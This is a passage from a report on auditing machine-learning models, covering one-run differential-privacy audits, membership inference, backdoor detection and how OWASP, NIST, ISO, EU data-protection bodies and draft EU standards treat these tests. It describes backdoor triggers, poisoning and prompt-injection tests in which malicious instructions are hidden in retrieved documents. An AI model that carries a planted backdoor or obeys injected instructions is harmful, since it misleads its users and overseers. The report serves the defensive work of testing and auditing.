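5. She counts the correct guesses and finds the largest ε that she can rule out because it would make so many correct guesses too unlikely.

Before she sees the model, the odds that a canary is in the training data are even. If the procedure has a given ε, and δ is zero, the finished model can shift those odds to e^ε to 1 at most. Her chance of being right is therefore at most

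e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The limit is 73% for an ε of 1 and 88% for an ε of 2. Steinke and colleagues proved that it applies to each canary even if she knows how the coins for the previous ones landed. For this limit, she can therefore treat her guesses as if each came from a separate training run.

If she makes 1,000 guesses and gets 900 right, the estimate of ε is ln(900/100), or about 2.2, and the lower bound at 95% confidence is about 2.0. This is close to the result from the 2,000 models, but she would need canaries that the attack guesses correctly 90% of the time.

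Steinke and colleagues tried the method on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries. With a proven ε of 8, the model's accuracy was 76%, compared with 78% without the audit.

| Proven upper limit on ε | Lower bound from one run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 |

These figures come from their strongest attacker, who saw every step of training and could insert gradients directly. When the attacker could only add pictures and inspect the finished model, the bounds became much weaker as the amount of ordinary training data grew. Adding more canaries didn't always help, perhaps because the model couldn't memorise them all. Steinke and colleagues also tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, which they admit lowers the true confidence, so an auditor should choose that number using separate data.

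The method saves computing time but often gives a bound well below the true ε. In an idealised example with bell-curve noise, the true ε was 4.38, but the best bound from 100,000 records was 2.675. The auditor faces a trade-off because extra guesses are less accurate, but making fewer guesses leaves more room for chance.

In *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025) describe three invented procedures that show what a single run can miss. The first, a version of the "name and shame" defence, publishes one randomly chosen record, so the auditor learns nothing about the thousands of others she also has to guess. The second publishes the whole dataset, but so rarely that one run will almost certainly show nothing. The third takes records that are each 0 or 1 and publishes only whether their total is odd or even. Someone who knows all but one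 of the records can work out the last, but the auditor can't because she doesn't know the others. All three procedures have an infinite ε, yet in one run her guesses would be about as good as chance.

The third problem, interference between records, also affects DP-SGD, because each training step adds up the effects of many records. Keinan and colleagues conclude that a one-run audit measures the protection of an average record, in a typical run, against an attacker with partial knowledge, which is weaker protection than differential privacy guarantees.

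Later researchers have tightened the bounds. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) uses a stronger attack on the finished model and reports significantly better bounds on CIFAR-10. *Let's Ask Gauss* keeps the canaries' scores as numbers because converting each to a yes-or-no guess loses information, but it mainly covers an attacker who sees all of training.

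*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) notes that the original method isn't tight for bell-curve noise, even with carefully chosen settings. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) claims to solve this by describing privacy with a curve of error rates instead of a single ε and δ, and reports tight bounds in several experiments without the trade-off over the number of guesses. It presents the result as applying to differentially private procedures in general, but the result can't hold for every procedure, because no statistical method can detect a severe privacy failure that didn't occur in the run it examined.

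An auditor who can do a few dozen runs should probably use the intermediate setup of Aerni and colleagues, with 64 models and 500 canaries. Having several models makes it possible to adjust for how difficult each record is, which Steinke and colleagues saw no obvious way to do with only one.

### Three kinds of access

**The auditor can have the model retrained.** This is the best case, and she can proceed in stages:

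1. She prepares canaries, tosses the coins and supplies only the included ones.
2. She supervises one training run and calculates the one-run bound.
3. If the budget allows, she repeats the run several dozen times and reports the attack's success on canaries and on ordinary clips.
4. If the carmaker claims a particular ε that is within reach of the test, she spends what is left on the most vulnerable record, as in the example with 2,000 models.

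An auditor can refute a claimed ε for the training procedure and measure how much the most exposed records leak, but can't prove that ε is as low as claimed.

**She has the finished model and the training data, but nobody will retrain it.** If the carmaker held back a random part of the data, she can treat the split as if she had tossed the coins herself and use the one-run calculation. Otherwise she can use the method that Cebere and colleagues call Zero-Run auditing:

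1. She collects clips that the model can't have trained on, such as clips recorded after training ended.
2. Without using the carmaker's model, she trains a classifier to estimate from each clip alone how likely it is to be in the training data.
3. She attacks the carmaker's model and makes her guesses.
4. She keeps each correct guess with a probability that depends on how easy it was to make without the model.
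5. She calculates the bound from the guesses that remain, and repeats the work with other classifiers to see whether the result holds.

For example, if snow alone makes a clip 80% likely to be new, the odds are 4 to 1, and she keeps a correct guess about it with probability 1/4. A clip with even odds always counts. In the experiment with Wikipedia text, the audit without this correction gave μ values of 0.725, 1.399 and 1.856, all more than twice the cautious bounds in the earlier table.

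The correction fails if the two groups have too little in common. Cebere and colleagues compared Enron emails, which some language models trained on, with a collection of spam. Simple classifiers separated the two with an AUC of about 0.98, and after the correction the lower bound was zero. Artificial records don't necessarily solve the problem, since classifiers could also separate real CIFAR-10 pictures from convincing synthetic ones with an AUC of at least 0.915.

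The auditor can therefore report a lower bound for leakage, but it holds only if her classifier didn't underestimate the differences between the groups, which nobody can prove from the data. Cebere and colleagues recommend publishing the classifier so sceptics can try to build a better one. A bound of zero means the test was inconclusive.

If she has enough computing power, she could also train her own comparison models on random halves of the carmaker's data and use them for LiRA. This suggestion is an inference, and the models' value depends on how closely she can copy the carmaker's training settings.

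**She can neither have the model retrained nor see its training data.** She can still query the model, but she needs some records that she knows were used to train it. The developer may have named a public dataset it used, or customers may be able to prove that the carmaker trained on their clips. She can then compare these with newer records and apply the same correction. The result covers only the kinds of record she could identify, which may not include the sensitive ones.

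If the auditor can't identify any training records, she can't calculate a true positive rate. With a language model, she could still try to extract private text and check it against an independent source. If the model outputs a long private document word for word, and nobody ever published it, she has good evidence of a leak. If she finds nothing, she should report that she couldn't assess the model's privacy. Fernández Llorca and colleagues described tests without the owner's data as often impossible, which remains a fair description of tests meant to show that a model passes.

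### Does a proof make the attacks unnecessary?

A developer that uses differential privacy may object that testing against a few known attacks adds nothing, because its proof covers every attack, including ones nobody has invented. This objection is strong if the proof is right, the code matches it and ε is small.

Many developers can't meet the last condition. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* cites a 2022 summary in which the best CIFAR-10 accuracy at an ε of about 1 was 60%, compared with more than 99% without privacy. Aerni and colleagues mention real deployments with guarantees as weak as an ε of 50. At that level, the proof rules out almost no attacks, so only a test can show how much the model leaks.

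Code may also fail to match its privacy proof. Tramèr and colleagues audited a published training method that reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST with a claimed ε of 0.21. They trained 100,000 models on the ordinary data and 100,000 on the same data plus one mislabelled digit with a checkerboard pattern in the corner. A simple loss threshold flagged 4,922 of the models trained with the digit and 174 of those trained without it. These results showed with extremely high confidence that ε was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value. They estimated that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence.

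They then found the error. DP-SGD and similar methods set the amount of noise according to the most that one record can change a training step. The code divided this maximum by the number of records in each batch, although the calculation had already accounted for batch size, so the noise was too small by a factor of 4,096. The developers accepted the finding and began correcting the code. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier implementations with very similar mistakes.

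The problem also occurs outside research code. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, checked 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations that affected their guarantees. Their tool runs a program on two datasets that differ by one record, using the same random numbers. It replays the noisy results from the first run during the second, so any step that is supposed to depend only on those results should come out the same. If it doesn't, private data has leaked into that step. The tool also measures how much the record changed the input to each noisy step and compares this with the change the programmer declared.

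These violations show that the guarantees didn't hold as stated, but they don't show that an attacker could recover anyone's data. They are still a good reason for an auditor to ask for the training code as well as the proof. A code check can find the faulty line and takes far less compute than training thousands of models, while an attack can reveal a fault that the code check wasn't designed to find. Neither can replace the proof, because only the proof can put an upper limit on ε.

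## What do existing guides and standards say about these two tests?

Published guides and standards now name backdoors and privacy attacks, and some tell developers to test for them, but they seldom explain how an auditor can show that a test worked. This gap is wider for backdoors than for privacy, where a test for membership inference has already been published and European data protection authorities expect developers to try such attacks on their models.

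### OWASP's list of 32 tests

OWASP, a software security nonprofit that runs open-source projects, released version 1 of its AI Testing Guide in November 2025. It classifies the guide as an incubator project, its label for early-stage work.

The guide has a separate test for each problem: 14 for applications, seven for models, six for infrastructure and five for data. Evasion has one of the model tests. OWASP spreads the other two threats over several tests:

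| Threat | Tests with a bearing on it |
|---|---|
| Backdoors | Poisoned training sets, runtime model poisoning, fine-tuning poisoning, supply chain tampering |
| Leakage of training data | Membership inference, inversion attacks, training data exposure, sensitive data leak |

An inversion attack uses a model's answers to reconstruct information about its training data.

None of the 32 titles includes the word "backdoor" or "trojan". The four tests in the first row are named after the routes by which a backdoor could get in, which helps a carmaker decide what to protect. But the auditor of a finished sign classifier needs to know whether it already contains a backdoor. Testing the training set won't reveal a backdoor that a supplier added by editing the weights, and the auditor can't test the training set at all if the carmaker withholds the footage.

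The membership inference test challenges the 2024 claim more directly. But Fernández Llorca and colleagues complained about the lack of *similar* guidelines, meaning ones comparable to the evasion checks, and a test's title is enough to answer only the first of the four questions. To be similar, a membership test has to ensure that the two groups of records differ only by chance, and include a case in which the attack is bound to do better, such as a deliberately overfitted model. Without these safeguards, a tester could repeat the mistake behind WikiMIA and measure the age of the records instead of the leakage.

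### A full procedure for evasion

OWASP also maintains a separate online guide, the AI Exchange. Its section on attacks on models, *AI security testing*, has step-by-step tests for evasion and for prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into a language model's input. It has no such tests for backdoors or membership inference.

The evasion test is a good model for the missing ones. Applied to the sign classifier, it would go roughly like this:

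1. The tester decides which altered images are feasible. She sets a limit on the change, using a norm or another measure of similarity, and considers the camera, the lighting and the timing. With a low-resolution camera, for example, an attacker can't control individual pixels precisely.
2. She searches for feasible images that would cause unacceptable harm. If the attacker could have the model's parameters, she starts with a white-box attack, trying changes spread across the picture as well as changes in one spot. She then tries a black-box attack, an attack prepared on a stand-in model, and educated guesses, such as whether the model takes a red balloon on a sidewalk for a stop sign. She can stop once any search succeeds.
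3. If she isn't sure an attacker could produce an image in real life, she tests that separately.
4. If she has found a feasible image that would cause unacceptable harm, the classifier fails. The carmaker adds protection and she repeats the test.

The tester should keep searching for as long as the attacker would be able and willing to. OWASP illustrates this with a model that estimates a horse's age from a picture. The tester skips the white-box attack because nobody is likely to steal the model, and the black-box attack finds nothing harmful. But the expected attacker is a machine-learning expert with several days to spare, so the tester trains a stand-in model on a database of horse pictures. She attacks the stand-in with projected gradient descent (PGD), and one of the resulting images causes a harmful error in the real model, so the real model fails the test.

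This procedure does well on two of the four questions because it describes the attacker in detail and gives the tester definite steps. It also has an acceptance criterion of a kind, but the organisation has to decide which harms are unacceptable, so two auditors could agree on every measurement and still reach different verdicts.

OWASP's evasion test is weak on sanity checks. It doesn't tell the tester to confirm that the attack succeeds more often when the permitted change is larger, or to compare the white-box and black-box results. OWASP sometimes allows the tester to skip the white-box attack, which makes that comparison impossible. Using several searches gives some protection, since a fault in one may not affect the others. But a carmaker could still pass the test because the attacks malfunctioned, so the best existing procedure doesn't fully reflect the lessons of 2018 and 2019.

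### Looking for backdoors with an accuracy test

OWASP lists model poisoning as one of three key threats to models that classify or predict, but leaves detecting it to performance validation. In that test, a tester checks the model against its specification using inputs that represent its intended use.

Performance validation can catch crude poisoning. If someone mislabelled a third of the carmaker's stop signs to ruin the classifier, accuracy on stop signs would drop and the tester would notice. But a backdoor like the yellow square doesn't lower accuracy on clean images. Even if five of 10,000 test images showed a stop sign with the square, and the classifier misread them all, accuracy would fall by only 0.05 percentage points.

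This advice effectively describes a test for a different fault, so an auditor who relied on it would pass almost every competently backdoored model.

OWASP's *Development-time threats*, another part of the Exchange, goes further for AI agents, which are systems that take actions with little supervision. The recommended measures against agent backdoors include:

- training that someone else can reproduce;
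- a record of who has handled the data and the model;
- adversarial testing before deployment;
- monitoring of the training data for statistical anomalies.

The first two would give an auditor much of what she needs to build control models. The third is the right thing to do, but she would still have to decide which detectors to run, how many models to run them on, and what to conclude if they found nothing. Monitoring the data is also sensible, though it may miss a small amount of poisoned data.

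### Asking a language model for John's number

OWASP's testing section comes closest to a privacy procedure in its prompt injection test. The tester collects known attacks, adapts them to the system and pairs each with an automatic check for success. She should try to extract data that the developer has identified as sensitive, whether it comes from the training data, a user's input or documents supplied to the model. She runs the test several times because the model's answers vary, and keeps the production filters on.

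In one of OWASP's examples, the tester asks for the phone number of someone called John and counts any series of digits as a success.

This check would flag possible leaks but is a poor measure of them. If a tester asks for 1,000 people's numbers and gets digits in 40 answers, all 40 numbers might be real, or the model might have invented them all. A real number may also have come from a document the system had just looked up, which is still a leak, but not from the training data. The check would also miss numbers spelled out in words.

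A tester could repair the example by comparing the answers with a list of real numbers from the training data. A better method is to invent numbers as canaries, add some to the training data and hold others back, then use matches with the held-back ones to measure how often the model produces a number by chance. OWASP encourages testers to tailor both the attacks and the detection methods, so these changes would fit its procedure. But they require access to the training data, and the whole approach is useless for the sign classifier because it returns only labels.

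OWASP's reviews of testing tools show the same imbalance. All five tools they include for models that classify or predict have evasion attacks, but only two (the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Armory) cover poisoning of a model during development, and only the Toolbox covers membership inference. OWASP explains that the poisoning tools simulate such attacks, so they would help an auditor build control models but not check the carmaker's model.

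The reviewers rate each tool on popularity, community support, scalability and ease of integration, but not on how well its attacks work, which matters more for an audit. An auditor who chose by popularity could pick the Toolbox's version of Auto-PGD, which did far worse than another library's version in the comparison by Cinà and colleagues.

### Good checks for other attacks

OWASP does have sanity checks for some newer attacks. One applies to systems that look up documents before a language model answers. The tester hides malicious instructions in a document, feeds it through the real system and confirms that the search retrieves it. She tests whether the model obeys the instructions only after this check succeeds. Without the check, she might conclude that the model had resisted an attack that never reached it.

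A backdoor auditor has the same reason to confirm that each planted trigger works before she runs a detector on her control models.

For agents, OWASP also tells testers to confirm that each safeguard works under normal conditions before they attack it. It tells them to decide the minimum coverage in advance, report success rates instead of a single pass or fail, and list every category of threat they didn't test. Under that last rule, an auditor who had only checked accuracy would have to report backdoors as untested, which would be better than a report that lists no problems and leaves the reader to assume backdoors were covered.

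These checks suggest that OWASP's contributors know how to write the kind of guidance that is missing. A fairly small edit would stop the AI Exchange from presenting performance validation as a general way to detect poisoning, but replacing it with a procedure for testing for backdoors would take a much larger one.

### NIST's common vocabulary

The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is the most useful of these documents for naming an attack. It gives separate identifiers to ordinary backdoors, clean-label backdoors, model poisoning, membership inference, property inference and reconstruction. If an auditor writes that she tested for ordinary backdoors (NISTAML.023) but not clean-label ones (NISTAML.021), a certifier can see what she left out. The identifiers prevent misunderstandings because researchers and companies use words such as "trojan", "poisoning" and "backdoor" loosely.

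The taxonomy also describes defences against each type of attack and outlines the limits of common defences. This information can help an auditor judge a carmaker's reasons for choosing a defence, which is part of the first criterion in the 2024 audit structure.

NIST's taxonomy is intended to inform other standards and "future practice guides" for assessing the security of AI systems, and is not itself a test manual. It doesn't recommend how much risk is acceptable, because this depends on the application. That is reasonable for a taxonomy that covers systems from chatbots to cars, but it means the auditor has to get her acceptance criterion elsewhere. The taxonomy's recommendations are voluntary, and NIST states that they create no legal requirement.

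### The two ISO standards

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27090, a standard on security threats to AI systems, in October 2026. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an outline by an independent commentator, describes at least a dozen threats, including data and model poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model inversion and prompt injection. Each gets about a page on what the threat is, its possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it.

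A page that has to do all this has little room for a test procedure. A backdoor auditor needs instructions for planting the triggers, training the controls, setting thresholds and calculating error rates. The standard's extensive reference list may include research that explains some of these steps. But two auditors could follow different references and run quite different tests, which a standard is supposed to prevent.

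"Detection" in the standard may not mean what an auditor needs it to mean. ISO27001security notes that the standard focuses on detecting threats, and that the word usually refers to attacks that are about to happen or in progress. For example, a company can watch for a flood of suspicious queries. But an auditor examines a poisoned classifier after the poisoning is over, and the trigger may not appear for years.

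The commentator also criticises the standard for largely disregarding threats from insiders. If this criticism is fair, the omission is especially serious for backdoors, because employees and contractors are among the people best placed to plant them. One annex maps attacks to the stages of a system's life and the assets involved, which should still help an auditor list the attacks to consider. Another covers federated learning, in which many users' devices train a model together. Fernández Llorca and colleagues had the greatest privacy concerns about this kind of scheme.

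The companion standard on privacy, ISO/IEC 27091, had not been published by early October 2026. According to the Serbian standards institute (ISS) project record, *ISO/IEC FDIS 27091*, the final draft was registered for formal approval on 13 July 2026. The standard's stated purpose is to help organisations find privacy risks throughout an AI system's life, evaluate the consequences and treat the risks.

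An earlier draft of ISO/IEC 27091 went to national standards bodies for a vote due by the end of February 2026. According to ISO27001security's outline, *ISO/IEC 27091*, one clause of that draft covers membership inference, extraction of training data, model inversion, poisoning and insiders. ISO27001security calls the advice on controls generic and gives limiting access, anonymisation, and filtering inputs and outputs as examples. The draft also discusses auditing and monitoring as ways to give assurance about privacy.

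Controls like these may well help, but listing them can't replace a test. HAMP, which alters a model's outputs to hide its real confidence, looked fairly private until Aerni and colleagues adapted their attack to it. A developer could apply a recommended control in good faith and still have a leaky model. The final text may be more specific than the draft, so an auditor should check it for a test procedure before relying on this outline.

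### What privacy authorities ask for

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, came closer to an acceptance criterion in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data can count as anonymous, so that data protection law no longer applies to the model itself, only if two probabilities are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model, and that someone could obtain such data by querying it, even unintentionally. The assessment must consider all means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

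The Board lists testing among the ways to support a claim of anonymity. It names tests for membership and attribute inference, exfiltration, repetition of training data, model inversion and reconstruction. It warns that resisting well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks, and tells authorities to look at the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of the tests.

The opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". Suppose an attack on the carmaker's classifier has a true positive rate of 3% on canaries at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The carmaker could call this insignificant because the attack misses 97% of the canaries. A regulator could reply that if an attacker tested equal numbers of training and other records, about 97% of those he identified as training records would be correct. Both descriptions would be accurate. The opinion also doesn't explain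 how an authority should judge the quality of a test, although this is where most published evaluations of the five defences went wrong.

In 2025 the French data protection authority, CNIL, announced PANAME, a project with the French cybersecurity agency and public research bodies to build a software library for testing whether models leak personal data. A shared library would make audits easier to compare, but any mistakes in its code would spread to everyone who used it, as happened with the faulty versions of PGD in the four popular evasion libraries.

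In Britain, approved researchers can analyse health records inside secure research environments but can't take the records out. If a researcher wants to take out a model trained on those records, staff must decide whether releasing it would also release patients' data. The GRAIMATTER project published recommendations for these decisions in 2022, and related software, SACRO-ML, runs membership and attribute inference attacks on a model before its release.

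This precedent is the hardest to reconcile with the 2024 claim by Fernández Llorca and colleagues that privacy guidance was missing, because it was already available when they wrote. They were studying vehicles and could easily have overlooked advice for hospitals. The obstacle they described, that the model's owner won't hand over the training data, doesn't arise here because the staff of a secure environment hold both the model and the records. An auditor of the sign classifier could use much the same tests if the carmaker gave her access to both the model and its training data.

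The Alan Turing Institute's entry *Membership Inference Attack Testing* links to the documentation of two attack libraries. It also cites research on testing language models fairly, which suggests random splits of the data, random sequences planted in the training text, and randomised fine-tuning. An auditor who follows that link will find the most important idea in a privacy test, because all three methods are versions of the coin toss.

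A separate NIST publication, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226, March 2025), explains what to check before trusting a developer's claim of differential privacy. The main checks include the value of epsilon and the unit of privacy, which might be a single clip or everything one customer contributed. The publication also describes hazards that can undermine the guarantee in practice.

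SP 800-226 therefore covers how to judge what a privacy proof guarantees, which is the part of a privacy audit that attacks do badly. It is much less useful to most developers, who offer no such guarantee for their models.

### ETSI and the German BSI

Two European bodies have documents that an auditor might expect to fill the gaps. ETSI, which sets telecommunications and security standards, published baseline security requirements for AI systems in 2025 as TS 104 223. They explicitly require testing but don't provide a test method.

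An earlier ETSI report on security testing of AI, TR 104 066, is closer to the subject. It covers test oracles, which are rules for deciding whether a system's response to a test is correct. An evasion tester can easily check a response by looking at the picture, but a backdoor tester has no oracle until she recovers a trigger. She also needs control models to evaluate her detector, and a rule for checking individual responses can't replace them.

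In 2021, BSI, the German cybersecurity office, published AIC4, a catalogue of criteria for auditing AI cloud services. Unlike most of these documents, it is written for auditors, and it includes criteria on security and robustness. It mainly helps them assess whether a provider has identified the threats, tested for them and responded to the results. But an auditor can confirm that a provider ran a backdoor scan every quarter without knowing whether the scan could find a backdoor.

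### The four questions

The table applies the four questions to the guides and standards that deal with attacks directly. OWASP's evasion test is included for comparison.

| Document | Names the attack | Sets out a procedure | Gives sanity checks | States an acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Exchange, evasion | Yes, with the attacker's access and effort | Yes | Few | Any feasible input with unacceptable harm is a failure |
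| AI Exchange, backdoors | Yes, as model poisoning | Only an ordinary performance test | None for hidden triggers | The model's own specification |
| AI Exchange, privacy | Yes, for extraction from language models | Yes, within the prompt injection test | None for where the data came from | Unacceptable harm, judged case by case |
| NIST taxonomy | Yes, in detail for both | Left to future guides | Left to future guides | Deliberately none |
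| ISO/IEC 27090 | Yes, including poisoning and membership inference | About a page of advice per threat | None in the outline | None in the outline |
| ISO/IEC 27091, draft | Yes, for privacy | General controls | None in the outline | None in the outline |
| Opinion 28/2024 | Yes, for privacy | No | Authorities should judge the quality of tests | "Insignificant" likelihood, without a figure |

The first column is nearly full and the third is nearly empty. It is much easier to agree on the names of attacks than on how to check a test, partly because a committee can name an attack without running one.

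### How much of the 2024 claim is left?

For backdoors, the claim still holds in substance. The documents in the table don't explain how an auditor can show that her detector would have found a backdoor if there had been one. The poisoning tests in OWASP's AI Testing Guide are the most likely exception, but their titles refer to data, fine-tuning and suppliers, not hidden behaviour in a finished model. The only definite instruction in the AI Exchange is to validate performance, which would miss the kind of backdoor that matters most. An auditor who had read all these documents would still have to put together her own protocol from research papers.

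For privacy testing, the claim that audit guidelines are missing is now too strong, and it was probably somewhat too strong when it was made. British research environments had recommendations by 2022. Since then, OWASP has published a membership inference test, the European Data Protection Board has named the attacks it expects developers to consider, and NIST has explained how to examine a claim of differential privacy.

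She still lacks a single document that covers the process from choosing records to reaching a verdict, with checks on the attack and a numerical pass mark. Most of the technical pieces exist, and the random assignment of records gives them a firmer basis than anything available for backdoors. The pass mark is missing because no experiment can determine how many customers a carmaker should be allowed to expose.

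## Who should write the guidelines?

No existing body seems able to write the missing guidelines alone, because the work consists of four jobs that need different skills:

1. Devising the method, which includes working out how to build control models, choose canaries and check that a test works.
2. Turning the method into a standard that two auditors would follow in the same way.
3. Setting the acceptance criterion, or deciding how much leakage, or how high a risk of a missed backdoor, is tolerable.
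4. Keeping hidden test models with known backdoors, so that somebody can grade an auditor's detectors.

The TrojAI programme gave the first and fourth jobs to different organisations. Universities and companies devised the detectors, and NIST and three other research institutions tested them. TrojAI was a research programme, so it had no reason to do the other two jobs.

There is a good argument for separating the people who write the guidelines from those who build the models and detectors. A carmaker wants a lenient pass mark, and the inventor of a detector wants test models that the detector handles well. *SoK: Machine Learning Governance* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes the relations between a model's owner, its users and its regulator as a game in which each pursues different objectives. It also describes a "trusted arbitrator", equated with the regulator, who audits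 the owner and settles disputes.

The table compares the main candidates. The entries are judgements, and individual organisations vary a lot.

| Candidate | Mandate | Expertise | Access to models | Speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic researchers | None | Strongest on attacks | Mostly public models | Fast | Good, but they may test their own inventions |
| ISO/IEC and European standards bodies | Strong in the EU, where the Commission requests standards | Depends on who volunteers | None of their own | Slow | Mixed, since companies help write the text |
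| NIST and its AI centre, CAISI | Measurement and voluntary guidance | Strong, after TrojAI | By agreement, or where weights are public | Medium | Good towards companies, weaker towards the government |
| National cyber agencies | Security of the state and vital services | Strong on security | Varies, but they can keep secrets | Medium | Doubtful where they have ties to intelligence services |
| Data protection authorities | Legal powers over personal data | Strong on law, uneven on attacks | Can demand it for an investigation | Slow | Strong |
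| Vehicle regulators | Legal power to approve cars | Strong on driving tests | Through the approval process | Slow | Fairly strong |
| Open projects such as OWASP | None | Depends on who volunteers | None of their own | Fast | Mixed, since sellers of tools can contribute |

### Researchers and open projects

Researchers are the obvious people to devise the method, since the advice on evasion testing came from researchers who broke one another's defences. They can also admit that a method failed and publish a better one a few months later, which a standards committee can't easily do.

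But they have little reason to do the duller parts. They can publish a paper on a new detector, but probably not on running twenty old detectors on the same control models every year. Free data may not be enough to change this. IARPA published thousands of models and opened its leaderboard to outsiders, yet Reese and colleagues write that they had hoped to involve the wider research community more than they did. A government that wants a test method maintained will probably have to pay for that work.

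OWASP could then turn the research into instructions. Its evasion test already has the right form, and it can correct a web page within days. By its own account, OWASP's AI Exchange also contributes text to ISO/IEC 27090 and the European cybersecurity standard, so a backdoor procedure it publishes could spread quickly, even if it is as poor as the advice to look for poisoning with an accuracy test. Someone who didn't write the procedure should therefore try it on real control models first.

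### From Article 15 to a European standard

The EU has the clearest legal basis for requiring tests for named attacks. Article 15 of its AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and border control. Where appropriate, providers of these systems must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks. The law covers backdoors and privacy as well as evasion, but it doesn't explain how to test for any of them.

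That was left to standards. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them (request M/593). If the Commission approves a finished standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the part of the law it covers. Companies can comply in other ways, but few would want to, because they would have to make their own case that they comply.

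The standard for this part of Article 15 is still a draft, prEN 18282. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence - Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) has a chapter on testing, with separate clauses on poisoning resistance, confidentiality and acceptance criteria. It classifies membership inference and model inversion as confidentiality attacks. Judging by these headings, the standard could fill much of the gap the 2024 study described.

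Judging by the page numbers, the whole chapter is about four pages long, and the clause on poisoning tests is at most a page. Adversarial testing has four subsections, including one on designing the test and one on what the attacker is assumed to know, while poisoning and confidentiality have none. A page is enough to require a backdoor test but hardly enough to explain how to build the controls and calculate the error rates.

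The draft also lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique isn't "reasonably attainable", if it justifies them in its technical documentation. This is sensible while backdoor detectors are so unreliable. But a provider could then replace the scan with a promise to choose its suppliers carefully, and an authority would need expertise to judge whether that was good enough.

Work on the standard began in October 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project entry from DIN, the German standards institute. CEN's record of the same project, also titled *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists a public enquiry from 15 May to 14 July 2026, followed by a formal vote. The Commission would still have to cite the published standard before anyone could rely on it for the presumption.

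In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the most important AI standards. After a positive enquiry, they can skip the vote, publish a draft directly and deal with the comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If a researcher used the enquiry to ask for positive controls in every backdoor test, the national members could approve the draft without them, and her comment would wait for the next version.

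The same push for speed has narrowed the group writing the text. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that CEN and CENELEC asked for small drafting groups of experts who were already active. They also postponed new proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request, M/593, until the enquiry on the requested standards is complete, including the work on comments. A separate standard on backdoor testing might therefore have to wait, unless its supporters could show that the request covers it.

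Statisticians and backdoor researchers who weren't already on the committee now have less chance to correct the standard, though small groups do write faster and delay makes a standard less useful. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announces that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has asked for more openness in this process. Cost is also a barrier to scrutiny, since DIN sells the German edition of the draft from €149.80.

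Legislators have at least given the committee more time. When the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, its Executive Vice President Henna Virkkunen argued that standards, specifications and guidelines had to be ready first, as TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reported. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The new dates, which Mondaq's *EU AI Act* also gives, are:

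- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and law enforcement;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU laws in Annex I, such as safety components.

According to ETUC, the Commission had wanted to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support. The law sets dates instead, so the duties could begin before the committee has settled how to test for a backdoor.

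### Where does this leave the carmaker?

The 2028 date is misleading for cars. Vehicle laws are in a part of Annex I where the Act's high-risk duties don't apply directly. Instead, the Commission has to take those duties into account when it writes detailed vehicle rules. The carmaker's sign classifier therefore wouldn't have to follow prEN 18282 unless the vehicle rules added similar requirements.

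Those rules could draw on the Act only for "safety components", and it was unclear whether a sign classifier is one. Fernández Llorca and colleagues pointed out that EU machinery law reserves the term for parts that a machine can function without, such as an emergency stop. Nearly every safety-relevant part of a self-driving car is also needed for driving, so almost none would count under that definition. According to Mondaq, the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines resolve this by giving the AI Act a definition independent of other product laws. That definition covers any part whose failure endangers people, which surely includes a classifier that could misread stop signs.

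Much of the technical detail in vehicle law comes from the United Nations, whose working party on automated vehicles has discussed AI since 2020. An advantage of UN rules is that many countries can adopt the same text. A UN rule with a backdoor test would matter more to the carmaker than a CEN standard, though the UN's vehicle experts would probably have to take most of the method from elsewhere.

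### The United States has testers but no required test

NIST has the best record of any public body on backdoor testing because it ran the tests in TrojAI. It can publish a method and persuade companies to use it, but it cannot require an audit.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, to lead assessments of AI systems from rival countries, including whether they might contain backdoors. It would be hard for CAISI to do this properly without a written method. If it published that method, auditors elsewhere could use it for free.

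But the mandate is narrow. CAISI can download a Chinese model whose weights are public, but it won't normally have the training data or settings it would need to build closely matched controls. A method designed for that situation would leave out some of the best evidence available to the carmaker's auditor. The plan also treats backdoors as a foreign threat, though a dishonest employee in any country can plant one.

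CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek measured how easily attackers could hijack them or get them to perform harmful tasks. Both weaknesses matter, but a model without either can still have a planted trigger.

CAISI's independence is also limited. It had been the AI Safety Institute for less than two years when the government renamed it and changed its priorities in 2025. A standard needs to outlast an administration, which is an argument for having CAISI help write it and another body own it.

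### Who decides what counts as a pass?

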